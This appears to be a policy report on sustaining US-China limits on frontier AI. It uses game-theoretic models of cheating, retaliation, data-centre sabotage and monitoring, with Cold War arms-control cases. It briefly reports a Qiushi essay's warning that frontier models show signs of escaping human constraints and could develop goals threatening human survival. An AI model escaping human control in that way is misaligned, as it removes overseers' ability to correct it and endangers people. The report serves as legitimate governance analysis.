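Ultraviolet light was just as harmful in 2012, when emissions began to rise, as in 2019, when they had fallen again. What had changed was that other countries knew about the breach and roughly where it was coming from. Fear had helped to produce the treaty, as the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 alarmed governments, and it may have made Beijing readier to act on the evidence. But it did not restrain factory owners who could save money with a banned gas. (There is no good evidence that the Chinese government approved of the production, so this was probably a failure to control firms at home and not a decision by the state to cheat.)

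The protocol also restricts trade in the banned chemicals with countries outside it, which makes staying out expensive. Barrett and Dannenberg cite these restrictions as a good example of the enforcement a treaty needs when uncertainty about a threshold stops fear from deterring countries. But the restrictions mainly explain why countries joined, and a fund that paid poorer countries to switch to substitutes also helped with that. They do little to explain why CFC-11 emissions fell after 2018. That fall followed from monitoring and the pressure it made possible.

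Scientists took more than five years to notice the rise and trace it. The delay was tolerable because a few years of extra emissions slow the ozone layer's recovery without undoing it. A secret AI project, however, could be finished in that time.

### Why fear fades

Fear tends to rise after alarming events. Baker and colleagues cite the responses to the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001, and suggest that an AI-enabled terrorist attack, a near miss or clear experimental evidence of a severe threat might have a similar effect. But this effect wears off. The historian Paul Boyer found that the share of Americans who named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64% in 1959 to 16% by the mid-1960s. The superpowers were still building weapons, but the mushroom clouds and fallout from their tests, the most visible signs of danger, had gone.

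A treaty that works removes the evidence that it was needed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government is 80% sure that a technology is dangerous, and thinks that a dangerous technology would cause a visible accident in 30% of years. After five years without an accident, its confidence should fall to 40%. But if the treaty prevented the accidents, their absence isn't evidence either way, and the government's confidence should stay at 80%. Officials who took office long after the signing may not distinguish between the two cases, particularly if their own laboratories tell them that the limits are out of date.

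Once a government's fear has faded, a strict ceiling becomes a liability. Like the calmer partner in the previous section, that government has more to gain from cheating the stricter the ceiling is. If a frightening event creates an opening for a treaty, negotiators would do well to use it to set up inspections and penalties that still work when people are less afraid. The 1963 negotiators instead got their treaty quickly by leaving out a ban on underground tests, which would have needed inspectors.

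States' fear of AI also competes with their fear of rivals. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which answered a call to prohibit superintelligence by pointing out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan to invest more than $53 billion in building it. On this argument, an American pause would hand China the advantage. Baker and colleagues describe lawmakers in both countries backing away from stricter AI rules for similar reasons, and quote a line from the Chinese debate: "[f]ailing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

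### Do Washington and Beijing fear the same thing?

By late 2026 both governments were speaking about the danger, though in different ways. The strongest statement came from Beijing on 16 November, when *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival.

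According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay's warning the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The post cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the essay doesn't call for slowing down. The warning is one sentence at the end of a paragraph on deepfakes, attacks on power and water systems, and autonomous weapons.

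Much of the rest of Qing Yuan's essay concerns the rival. Qing Yuan blames "individual countries" for repeated rounds of export controls and argues that these have reduced trust between the great powers and delayed cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. Qing Yuan wants red lines and permanent human control, but also room for industry to experiment, and advises building trust first on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. A ceiling on frontier AI would come near the end of this process, if at all.

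Trump's statements are harder to interpret. *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (IANS, 2026) reported that, along with his warning against regulation in Shenzhen, he acknowledged that the risks of AI needed careful management. jacquesthibs takes the post's title from another Trump remark, that superintelligence "may be too super". This sounds more worried than his earlier dismissals of any threat to humanity. But his administration uses "superintelligence" loosely, so he may not have meant a system beyond human control.

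In arguing that America should keep its lead, Bessent attributed part of the danger to Chinese AI. He said that attackers were using Chinese models in cyberattacks, and he expected Washington to curtail Chinese firms' remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, AsiaOne reported. Chinese developers may not share the fear of superintelligence either. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have begun to take human-level AI seriously, but not yet AI far beyond it. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", which is close to the process that the *Qiushi* essay warns about.

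The two governments therefore agree in public that humans should stay in control, but neither has said that it fears a catastrophe more than it fears coming second. They might be more afraid than they admit, since a frightened government would still have reasons to sound calm, such as reassuring investors and not looking desperate for a deal.

Americans appear more worried about AI than their president is. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute poll, 64% thought that superintelligence should not be developed until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. Roussel and colleagues say a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated this finding. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. Roussel and colleagues treat such figures as signs that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, which in their model makes a moratorium easier to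 sustain.

The Chinese public seems more positive about AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents said that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. That question is about everyday products, and someone who likes a chatbot may still fear superintelligence. Ipsos's Chinese sample is also more urban and better educated than the country as a whole. Still, an American president who wanted a strict limit could probably find voters to support it, while a Chinese leader would have to rely much more on the party's own judgement of the danger.

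## When does the prospect of retaliation hold a treaty together?

A government that isn't very afraid of AI may still keep to a limit because, if it cheated, the other side would stop restraining itself. That would happen later, so the prospect deters only a government that cares enough about the future. Let δ be the weight it gives to the next period relative to the present one. If δ is 0.9 and each period is a quarter of a year, a payoff of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes next quarter and 0.81 if it comes the quarter after.

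Suppose the payoffs in the four-outcome table now arrive every quarter. If both states always comply, each gets C every time, which adds up to C/(1 − δ). A state that cheats gets T for k quarters, until its rival finds out. From then on both race for good, and it gets R. Its total is

[(1 − δᵏ)T + δᵏR] / (1 − δ),

so compliance is at least as good as cheating if

δᵏ ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

In the smooth-risk illustration with L at 2 and δ at 0.9, the rival has to discover cheating within six quarters for the prospect of retaliation to deter it. T is 0.3125, C is 0.25 and R is 0.1875, so the right-hand side is 0.5. The left-hand side is 0.53 after six quarters and 0.48 after seven.

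If L rises to 10, the payoffs shrink but the threshold stays at 0.5, because a cheat's quarterly gain over complying always equals its later quarterly loss from racing instead of complying. Greater fear therefore doesn't make retaliation a better deterrent in this model.

The formula assumes that the victim can still respond when it discovers the cheating, but a decisive lead in AI could remove that ability. The next table shows how late detection can come, first without this risk and then with a 10% chance each quarter that the secret project achieves a breakout, after which the cheat keeps getting T permanently.

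| Weight on the next quarter (δ) | Latest detection, no risk of breakout | Latest detection, 10% risk per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 quarters | 2 quarters |
| 0.9 | 6 quarters | 3 quarters |
| 0.95 | 13 quarters | 4 quarters |

Slow detection is enough to deter a patient government if there is no risk of breakout. Patience helps much less when a breakout is possible, because the cheating state also looks forward to a future in which nobody can punish it. T is a modest value for a breakout. If a breakout brought 1 a quarter instead, a state with δ at 0.9 would gain on average from cheating even if its rival always found out after a single quarter.

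A known end date causes a related problem. If both governments were sure that superintelligence would settle their contest in 2032 whatever the treaty said, neither could punish cheating that took place in the last quarter before then. Each would expect the other to cheat in that quarter, so the threat of retaliation couldn't deter cheating in the quarter before it either, and so on back to the present. Uncertainty about the date prevents this unravelling, but a growing belief that the end is close still lowers δ.

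### Gas and bombing in the Second World War

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibits the use of poison gas in war, but it set up no inspectors or penalties. Before ratifying it, Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that it would stop binding them if another country broke it (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*), so they were promising only not to use gas first.

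Germany and the Western Allies then fought for more than five years with large stocks of gas, and neither side used it as a weapon against the other. (The Nazis did use gas to murder prisoners, who could not retaliate.) In the 1930s Italy had used mustard gas in Ethiopia, and Japan used gas in China, against opponents who could not respond with gas of their own. This contrast is good evidence that the prospect of retaliation deterred gas use, although it isn't a clean test. Japan had signed the Geneva Protocol but not ratified it, and gas was awkward for armies that wanted to move fast. German leaders also seem to have believed, wrongly, that the Allies had nerve agents like their own, so the retaliation they feared was partly imaginary.

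Lamberth and Scharre compare gas with nuclear weapons, which cause far more suffering but which nuclear states won't give up. They conclude that arms control works most often for weapons "that are not especially valuable". In the formula, such weapons have a T only slightly above C, so even a weak threat is enough, but advanced AI is too valuable to fit this description.

Restraint in bombing cities was more fragile. According to Lamberth and Scharre, Hitler at first held back from attacking British cities because he feared that Britain would do the same to German ones. In August 1940, German aircraft flew off course and bombed central London by mistake. Britain then bombed Berlin, and Hitler ended the restraint by ordering the Blitz. One navigational error had such large consequences because both governments could see what had happened and respond.

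An AI treaty under which every apparent breach led to a permanent race would run the same risk. With the payoffs above, δ at 0.9 and a 5% chance each quarter that a false alarm starts the race, the treaty would last five years on average. Two states that never cheated would lose almost a third of their gain from the treaty over racing.

### Nuclear promises without inspectors

In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban, but they signed no agreement to stop. At the end of 1959 Dwight Eisenhower announced that the United States was free to resume but would give notice first. France, which had not promised to stop, tested its first bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it carried out more than fifty tests in just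 over two months. The United States tested underground two weeks after the first Soviet explosion but did not begin a large atmospheric series until April 1962.

Nobody could have hidden those Soviet tests, and the Americans were always going to respond. The threat of retaliation still failed, probably because Soviet leaders preferred a world in which both sides tested to one in which neither did. If R is greater than C, the right-hand side of the formula is above 1 and no amount of patience can satisfy it, so the threat of a race can't deter a government that wants one. The Soviet scientists had also prepared in secret, which gave their country months of atmospheric testing before the Americans caught up. For AI, the equivalent would be a state that obeyed a ban on large training runs while preparing to start one.

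SALT II, which capped US and Soviet long-range missiles and bombers, held for years without being ratified. Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in June 1979, but the Soviet Union then invaded Afghanistan and the Senate never voted on the treaty. Each government said it would keep to the limits as long as the other did. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against the treaty, but in 1985 he decided to retire a missile submarine to stay within the limits.

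The Soviet Union developed a new missile, the SS-25, and encrypted test data that it was supposed to share under SALT II. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, count both as violations and point out that they did not make the agreement collapse. SALT II held up slightly less well than that suggests. Reagan cited Soviet violations in May 1986 when he announced that its limits would no longer bind the United States, and that November a newly equipped bomber put the United States over one of those limits. Still, the American response took years and was small, and in 1987 the two sides agreed to ban a whole class of missiles.

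During the Cold War, the United States could respond slowly to Soviet violations of nuclear arms treaties without much risk. It could count silos and submarines by satellite, and when each side had thousands of warheads, a few extra missiles could not give either a decisive lead.

Egel and Vaynman describe reciprocal violation, or more commonly withdrawal, as the basic punishment in arms control, but it ends the agreement for everyone. Milder punishment can be enough if detection is quick. Suppose, with the same payoffs and δ at 0.9, that both sides race for a while after a breach and then return to the limits. If the victim detects the breach after two quarters, the race must last three quarters to wipe out the cheat's gain, and if detection takes four quarters, it must last eight. A temporary race works only if the parties can undo what they did in the meantime. They can scrap extra missiles,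 but researchers would still remember what they had learned from a more capable AI system.

The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991 had no treaty text and no verification. On 27 September George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical ones from its ships, and he invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later. The two sides took thousands of warheads out of service.

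American officials later concluded that Russia had not done everything it had promised, yet Washington did not bring its weapons back. So fear of retaliation can't be what kept the United States to its word. Its commanders had little use for nuclear artillery in Germany once the Warsaw Pact was gone, and Bush was worried about who would end up controlling Soviet warheads as the country fell apart. For the Americans at least, C was probably above T before anyone made a promise. The initiatives show how quickly rivals can swap concessions they want to make anyway, but we can learn little from them about holding a rival to a limit it would rather break.

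### What the laws of war show

Measuring how often retaliation works takes many cases, and the political scientist James Morrow collected them for the laws of war, which states have to enforce on each other while fighting. His data cover 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Each observation covers how one state behaved toward one enemy in one of nine areas, such as prisoners, gas, aerial bombing or conduct at sea. France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War is one observation, and Germany's treatment of French prisoners is another.

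*The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow, 2009) describes how researchers graded the seriousness and frequency of a state's violations, each on a four-point scale. Multiplying the two grades gives a rough score from 1, for no violations, to 16. The researchers also recorded how clearly the acts were illegal and whether the central authorities intended them or punished the soldiers responsible.

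Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) found that reciprocity is stronger when both enemies have ratified the relevant treaty. Democracies that ratify are more likely to comply, while ratification makes no difference to how other states behave. Compliance is worse on subjects where individual soldiers have more opportunity to break the rules. The central pattern, as Lamberth and Scharre summarise it, is that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Democratic institutions sometimes slowed that response, but restraint by one side alone was rare.

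Ratification matters even when retaliation does the enforcing. Morrow argues that each side learns from a public treaty what the other will treat as a violation, and that retaliation can't deter either side until they share this understanding. If so, an AI treaty needs a limit that both governments can recognise. A ban on "dangerous training runs" would leave them arguing about whether a violation had occurred. Lamberth and Scharre likewise find that complete bans have generally held better in wartime than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances.

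Morrow's later book, *Order within Anarchy*, reports that violations occur early in wars. The underlying theory predicts this for states that accept a treaty and then break it for strategic advantage, because they have the most to gain by striking before the enemy has adjusted.

Morrow acknowledges that the data do not test tit-for-tat responses directly. Each score covers a whole war, because nobody could reconstruct the full sequence of atrocities and responses for so many conflicts. The scores can show that enemies behaved similarly, but usually not that one was responding to the other. A long and bitter war might make both sides cruel without any retaliation. Soldiers also tend to notice when the enemy is using gas or killing prisoners, whereas a government might not notice a secret AI training run.

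### Data centres as hostages

If a rival could win an AI race before anyone responded, the threat of a race would no longer deter it, so the retaliation would have to be faster and do more damage. The best-known design is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast. Under it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 by banning an intelligence explosion, the rapid progress that might follow once AI systems do AI research. But companies keep building data centres, so the longer the treaty lasts, the more compute they have to race with if it fails.

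To hold a treaty together, Plan A would let each power destroy the other's new data centres. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, described two ways of doing this in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. American chips could stop working unless they kept receiving a code from China, and Chinese chips unless they received one from the United States. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its in Canada, where the rival could seize them. Kokotajlo expects the staff would wreck the chips rather than let an enemy capture them. The aim is to destroy the machines with little bloodshed, whereas missile strikes on data centres near Washington could easily start a world war.

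Forethought, a research organisation, supports much of the plan but doubts that this part would work. It estimates in *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that took a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040, so the longer the treaty lasted, the less time there would be to respond. Detection within six quarters is ample in the illustration at the start of this section, but here even a few days might be too long. A cheat could also station troops to defend its data centres, or copy its new system elsewhere before they were destroyed.

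Forethought worries most that the victim would choose not to carry out the threat. In nuclear deterrence, the fear of a counterstrike discourages each side from striking first. Here the same fear protects the cheat, because if China breaks the treaty and the United States destroys its data centres, China will destroy America's in return. The United States would be ruining its own economy to punish a breach that had already happened.

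China would have a further reason to hesitate before retaliating. In Plan A each country also keeps some older compute in storage, out of its rival's reach, and most of this stored compute is American. Forethought calculates that mutual destruction would cut China's compute from about half of America's to a tenth. If a race followed, China would be more likely to lose it.

Kokotajlo accepts that the damage would be huge and regards this as useful, since nobody should destroy an economy over a tariff dispute. A country would retaliate this way only to stop something worse. Suppose, using invented figures, that losing the data centres does a country 20 units of harm and that defeat by a rival's superintelligence, or extinction, does it 100. If the attack would remove that danger completely, it is worthwhile only when the probability of the danger is above 20%. If the economy comes to depend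 on AI so heavily that the harm from losing the data centres doubles, the probability has to exceed 40%. Greater fear of AI makes the threat of this kind of retaliation more believable, so the threat weakens when fear fades.

In the interview, Kokotajlo describes how that could end. After several quiet years, the United States might elect a president who strongly favours AI, and some American companies might say they now see a safe path to superintelligence. Other governments might doubt this but not be frightened enough to wreck their economies over it, so the United States would call their bluff. Kokotajlo thinks this would still be better than an unrestrained race today, because the world would have had years to prepare and the other countries would have judged the danger to be modest. His argument depends on that judgement being correct, and he names mistakes by regulators as his greatest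 concern.

One of Forethought's suggestions is to program highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres whenever they detect a breach, without a human decision. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm would trigger the same bombing as a real violation. A government could no longer wait, which is what officials most need to be able to do when the evidence is ambiguous.

Even with people in charge, vulnerable data centres could make a crisis more dangerous. Friedman objects that their vulnerability would tempt countries to seize, sabotage or destroy them first. Nuclear submarines can wait at sea because they would survive an attack and could still retaliate, which a data centre in Mongolia could not do. A government that thought its rival was about to strike might therefore feel it had to use its compute at once or lose it.

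The threatened punishment is too severe for lesser disputes, so the treaty needs another way to settle them. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan explains how each side could destroy the other's compute but has almost no procedure for reaching decisions. Kokotajlo expects ordinary diplomacy, such as tariffs, to deal with lesser disputes. Arms control has long used a more regular procedure. Egel and Vaynman note that, beginning with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, agreements between Washington and Moscow included joint commissions to work through doubts about compliance. An AI treaty with such severe penalties would need a commission even more, because an accident can easily look like a breach.

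A treaty that limited new data centres but let AI software improve slowly could avoid much of the risk of an explosive collapse, because the parties would need time to build extra compute before they could use it. Forethought leans towards starting this way, partly because it is easier to add data centres later than to persuade anyone to destroy them. Kokotajlo finds this approach reasonable but points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Better software would also be easier to leak to a secret project.

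### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Some strategists think retaliation could work without any agreement on limits. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), an idea set out in 2025, a state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They might start by quietly corrupting a training run and go as far as bombing a data centre. Supporters argue that AI projects are so easy to sabotage that the great powers already deter each other this way.

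Unlike the threat of a race, the threat of sabotage can deter a leader who cares nothing for later rounds, because sabotage can prevent the breakout itself. Suppose, for illustration, that a state values restraint at 3, a successful breakout at 10 and a sabotaged attempt at −1. Cheating then has the higher expected value unless the rival has at least a 64% chance of stopping it. The threat may also be easier to believe than one of mutual destruction, because the saboteur keeps its own data centres, at least at first.

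But the rival must still learn about the project in time and guess how close it is to success. It may attack ordinary research if it strikes too early, or act too late if it waits. Covert sabotage also makes accidents harder to interpret. Training runs fail for innocent reasons, and an engineering team that expects sabotage may blame a foreign government for its own bug. The team would have little reason to believe that government's denial, since it had threatened such sabotage.

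The target might also treat a strike on a data centre as an act of war rather than a punishment and respond with conventional weapons, particularly if people had died. To protect against such strikes, a state could disperse its compute or move it underground. This would make the compute harder to destroy but also harder to find, which would weaken any treaty that relied on inspectors counting data centres.

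## How likely must detection be before cheating stops paying?

In the previous section's examples, a rival always discovered cheating after a fixed number of quarters. Real inspectors might find a secret project within a month or never find it. American arms controllers allowed for this with a standard they called effective verification. The negotiator Paul Nitze told the Senate this meant that the United States should detect any militarily significant breach early enough to respond and "deny the other side the benefit of the violation" (quoted in Hafemeister 2005, *Presidential Report to the Congress*).

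In a 1987 speech reproduced in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), Nitze conceded that the Soviet Union might hide a missile. Only a right to inspect anywhere at any time might have ruled that out, and the United States did not want to give Soviet inspectors the same right in America. He argued that the treaty would still work, because the United States would notice any attempt to test hidden missiles or train troops to use them, and because the ability to detect and respond would deter cheating. In 1985 Allan Krass, writing for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, concluded that detection in time to respond was the only workable standard.

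But the standard does not specify how likely detection must be. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) works out an answer for a pause in AI development like the one in *AI 2040*, which would last from 2035 to 2040.

### How long a paused leader stays ahead

Gan's model has two countries, a leader and a follower that is six months behind. Both agree to pause, but the follower might secretly carry on. It can advance through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of know-how from the leader. According to RAND, diffusion is hard to stop because insights about algorithms exist in code, documents and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

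A follower that relies on diffusion needs more than six months to catch up with a paused leader, because it has less and less left to learn. Suppose the leader is 30 units ahead, and the follower has been gaining 5 units a month, 1 from its own research and 4 from diffusion. At that speed it would close the gap in six months. But once the leader stops, diffusion shrinks along with the gap, to 2 units a month at the halfway point and almost nothing at the end. Catching up takes about 12 months. If a is the follower's own monthly progress, G the gap and δ the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, the catch-up time is

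ln(1 + δG/a) / δ.

Gan's full model, in which research speeds up as AI improves, also gives a catch-up time of 12 months, with diffusion supplying 81% of the follower's initial progress. Gan calculated that share from the AI Futures Project's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time rather than measuring it.

The response window, w, is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. Gan first assumes that the leader can restart immediately, so w is 12 months.

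### How much monitoring deters a breach

If one country cheats, monitoring produces an average of m findings of evidence per month. The findings arrive at random, so the chance that none arrives within the window of w months is e^(−mw). If one arrives in time, the other country restarts and both race. Otherwise the cheat achieves a breakout.

Gan's payoffs fit the four-outcome table from the start of this report, with C at 2.5, T at 3.2, R at 1.0 and S at 0.6. Gan assumes that survival is worth 1 to each country and full strategic control is worth 4, which the two share equally if both pause or both race. The assumed chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both race. If both pause, each country therefore has a 90% chance of surviving with half the control, which is worth 3. Subtracting 0.2 for the burden of pausing gives 2.5.

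Against a rival that complies, a cheat can expect

e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R.

Compliance brings C. (Each country pays for the monitoring whether or not it cheats, so that cost cancels out.) Compliance is at least as good as cheating if e^(−mw) × (T − R) is no more than C − R. Taking logarithms gives the least monitoring that deters:

m ≥ ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / w.

With Gan's numbers the logarithm is 0.383, so a 12-month window requires 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. Monitoring at that rate has a 32% chance of exposing a breach in time. That is enough because a cheater then has a 68% chance of getting 3.2 and a 32% chance of getting 1.0, for an expected value of 2.5, the same as it would get by complying.

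The required chance of detection equals (T − C) / (T − R), the same fraction from the previous section that limits how late detection can come. The length of the window doesn't change the required chance, but reaching it in a shorter window takes more monitoring.

Deterring a calculating state takes much less monitoring than preventing a catastrophe. At the minimum level needed for deterrence, a state that tried to cheat would succeed 68% of the time. If the treaty's designers misjudged the payoffs and T were really 3.5, cheating would be worth 2.7, so the state would cheat and probably get away with it. The odds also wouldn't deter a leader who was overconfident about hiding a project, or an agency that ran one without permission. To hold the chance of a successful breach to 10%, monitoring would have to produce 0.19 findings a month, six times as many as deterrence requires.

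### How much monitoring the parties will accept

Either country can refuse the agreement and race, for a payoff of R. It will therefore accept monitoring only if this lowers its payoff by no more than C − R, its gain from mutual restraint. In Gan's example that gain is 1.5, of which 0.9 comes from the lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from money not spent on development. Gan assumes that each unit of m lowers a country's payoff by 27, so neither country will accept more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month.

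The least monitoring that deters cheating costs 0.86, more than half of the gain. With the most monitoring these two governments would pay for, a breach would still have a 51% chance of success, so they would never pay for monitoring that reduced that chance to 10%.

The figure of 27 is invented, and real equipment may be relatively cheap. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the initial verification hardware for Plan A would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. But this hardware mainly monitors declared data centres, and finding an undeclared one might cost much more.

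If the parties will accept at most 0.056 findings a month and deterrence requires at least 0.383/w, the shortest window w that an agreement can survive is 6.9 months.

### Why the window shrinks during a pause

The capability gap stays the same if both countries comply, but their compute keeps growing. A secret project that starts in the second year of the pause has more chips than one that starts on the first day, so it catches up faster. In Gan's main example, compute doubles every six months and the pause is due to last 36 months.

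| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, and the agreement's value drops below that at month 18.9, when the window falls below 6.9 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but the governments would rather race than pay for the inspections. A detection standard fixed at the start would also fail. Finding a breach within ten months is enough on the first day, but a year later the follower would overtake in under nine months.

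If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation is supportable until month 31.8. After that, so little of the pause is left that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheat could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't begin, because it would need a window of 13.8 months. Cooperation also ends sooner if the leader reacts slowly: at month 14.8 if it takes one month to restart, and at month 10.9 if it takes two.

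These dates aren't forecasts, but even the most favourable is well short of Plan A's five years. How long cooperation lasts depends heavily on how fast compute grows. If compute doubles every three months, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9. Gan's main assumption, a fourfold increase each year, may already be high. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that OpenAI's stock of compute has been growing about 2.2-fold a year, although this seems to measure its dollar value, and computing power may have grown faster because chips also improve.

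Negotiators could slow the rise in the cost of detection by limiting compute itself, whose growth Gan takes as given. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight sets of proposals for AI agreements and their verification, two of which include caps on chip production. But a cap might not stop the rise entirely. They also warn that hidden sites become harder to find as dangerous AI requires less compute, which would make each site more expensive to detect.

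### Safety research and closer rivals

The parties can also lengthen an agreement by making cooperation worth more. In one version of Gan's pause, the follower commits to as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors check that it does this research. Gan's simulations suggest that this would cut the risk of catastrophe by about a third during a pause that both countries honour. In the example, this lowers the risk from 10% to 6.8% and raises C from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and both countries are willing to spend more on monitoring, so cooperation lasts until month 25.5 instead of 18.9. This gain disappears if checking the research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

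This probably overstates the benefit, because Gan raises only C. Researchers would keep what they had learned about safety if the agreement collapsed, so a later race would also be less dangerous. That would raise R and T, and a higher R reduces what each country gains by cooperating.

Agreements between closer rivals are harder to sustain. Suppose the follower is still six months behind but makes more of its progress through its own research. Unlike progress from diffusion, this progress does not fade as the follower catches up.

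| Follower | Window at the start (months) | Cooperation supportable until |
|---|---|---|
| 81% of progress from diffusion | 12.0 | Month 18.9 |
| 61% from diffusion | 9.1 | Month 8.0 |
| 41% from diffusion | 7.6 | Month 2.5 |
| None from diffusion | 6.0 | Never |
| None from diffusion, and as much compute as the leader | 4.4 | Never |

Deterring the follower in the last row takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring the one in the first. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could begin even with this follower, because the minimum window would fall to 3.4 months.

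If the two countries start level, any secret progress immediately puts the cheating country ahead, so an agreement can work only if a small lead is not decisive. Cooperation can be sustained until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes 12 months' worth of full-speed progress, but it can never be sustained if six months' worth is enough.

A leader that expects to win a race can also make the follower harder to deter. If the leader would end up with 55% of strategic control instead of 50%, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the date moves forward to month 10.8. A leader may therefore have to offer the follower better terms to make the agreement last.

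### Fast detection when leaving is easy

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of their series on hardware guarantees, argue that an agreement may be more stable if chips only report what they have been used for than if they block forbidden work. A state can easily leave an agreement based on reporting, but so can its rival once it learns of the breach, so the first to defect gains little. If the chips enforce the rules, a state that secretly finds a way around them can do the forbidden work while its rival's chips still block it.

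Aarne and Petrie give the existing balance of power a value of 1 and both defeat and catastrophe a value of 0. If W is the value of winning a race, D the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and q the chance that the first to defect wins if it doesn't, cheating pays only if

W × (1 − D) × q > 1.

If W is 1.5 and D is 10%, cheating pays only if q exceeds 74%. Immediate detection would keep q near 50%, far below that threshold. But if W is 2, the threshold drops to 56%, and even a modest head start makes cheating tempting.

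The argument fits Gan's model, in which the leader's delay in restarting shortens the agreement. If unlocking the leader's chips took two months, cooperation would end at month 10.9 instead of 18.9.

Aarne and Petrie allow one exception, which is that reporting alone would be too weak if a very short breach could bring a decisive advantage. With nearly real-time verification, they think a cheater would have to gain that advantage within hours, which they did not find plausible in 2025. The compute stockpiled under Plan A could make this more plausible, because it would speed up any intelligence explosion.

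### Where the numbers could mislead

Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The dates also depend on what counts as losing. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6. The breach is therefore decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead.

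Deterrence also requires the victim of cheating to prefer racing to waiting. It does under Gan's payoffs, where racing (R) is worth 1.0 and waiting (S) is worth 0.6, but those payoffs assume a 40% risk of catastrophe in a race. In the simulation based on the AI Futures Project's figures, the risk is 80%. At that level, the leader would rather let the follower race alone than race too, so no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough to make the threat of racing believable, but cooperation can then be sustained only until month 10.4.

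When the risk is much lower, at 28%, the threat to restart the race is believable from the outset, but the countries gain so little from cooperating that they will pay for enough monitoring for only about three days. Greater fear makes this threat less believable because a race adds to the danger, but it does not have that effect on the threat to destroy a rival's data centres.

The game covers a single review period and ignores discounting. Repeated renewals could make cooperation easier, because each side would have future gains to protect. Discounting would make it harder, because being caught late would matter less to a cheat.

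Even when both limits allow an agreement, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, as in any assurance game. At the minimum level of monitoring, a state should comply only if it is certain that its rival will, because complying is no better than cheating if the rival complies and worse if the rival cheats. Raising m from 0.032 to 0.045 on the first day would lower the required confidence in the rival's compliance to about 52%, but monitoring would then use up four fifths of the gain from the agreement.

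Gan assumes that every finding is true and public, but American officials could not agree on whether the Soviet Union had broken a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests. Hafemeister, who worked on the question at the State Department, recalls that the agencies split three to three in 1987 and that Reagan charged Moscow with a "likely" violation. Measurements at the Soviet test site in 1988 and a better allowance for its geology undermined the charge, and George H. W. Bush withdrew it in 1990. Hafemeister believes that politics had influenced the original finding, because the charge eased the pressure on Washington to accept a complete test ban.

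False accusations weaken deterrence as well as trust. If a complying country had a 10% chance of facing a race anyway because of a false finding, compliance would be worth 2.35 instead of 2.5. The chance of catching a real cheat would have to rise from 32% to 39% to deter cheating.

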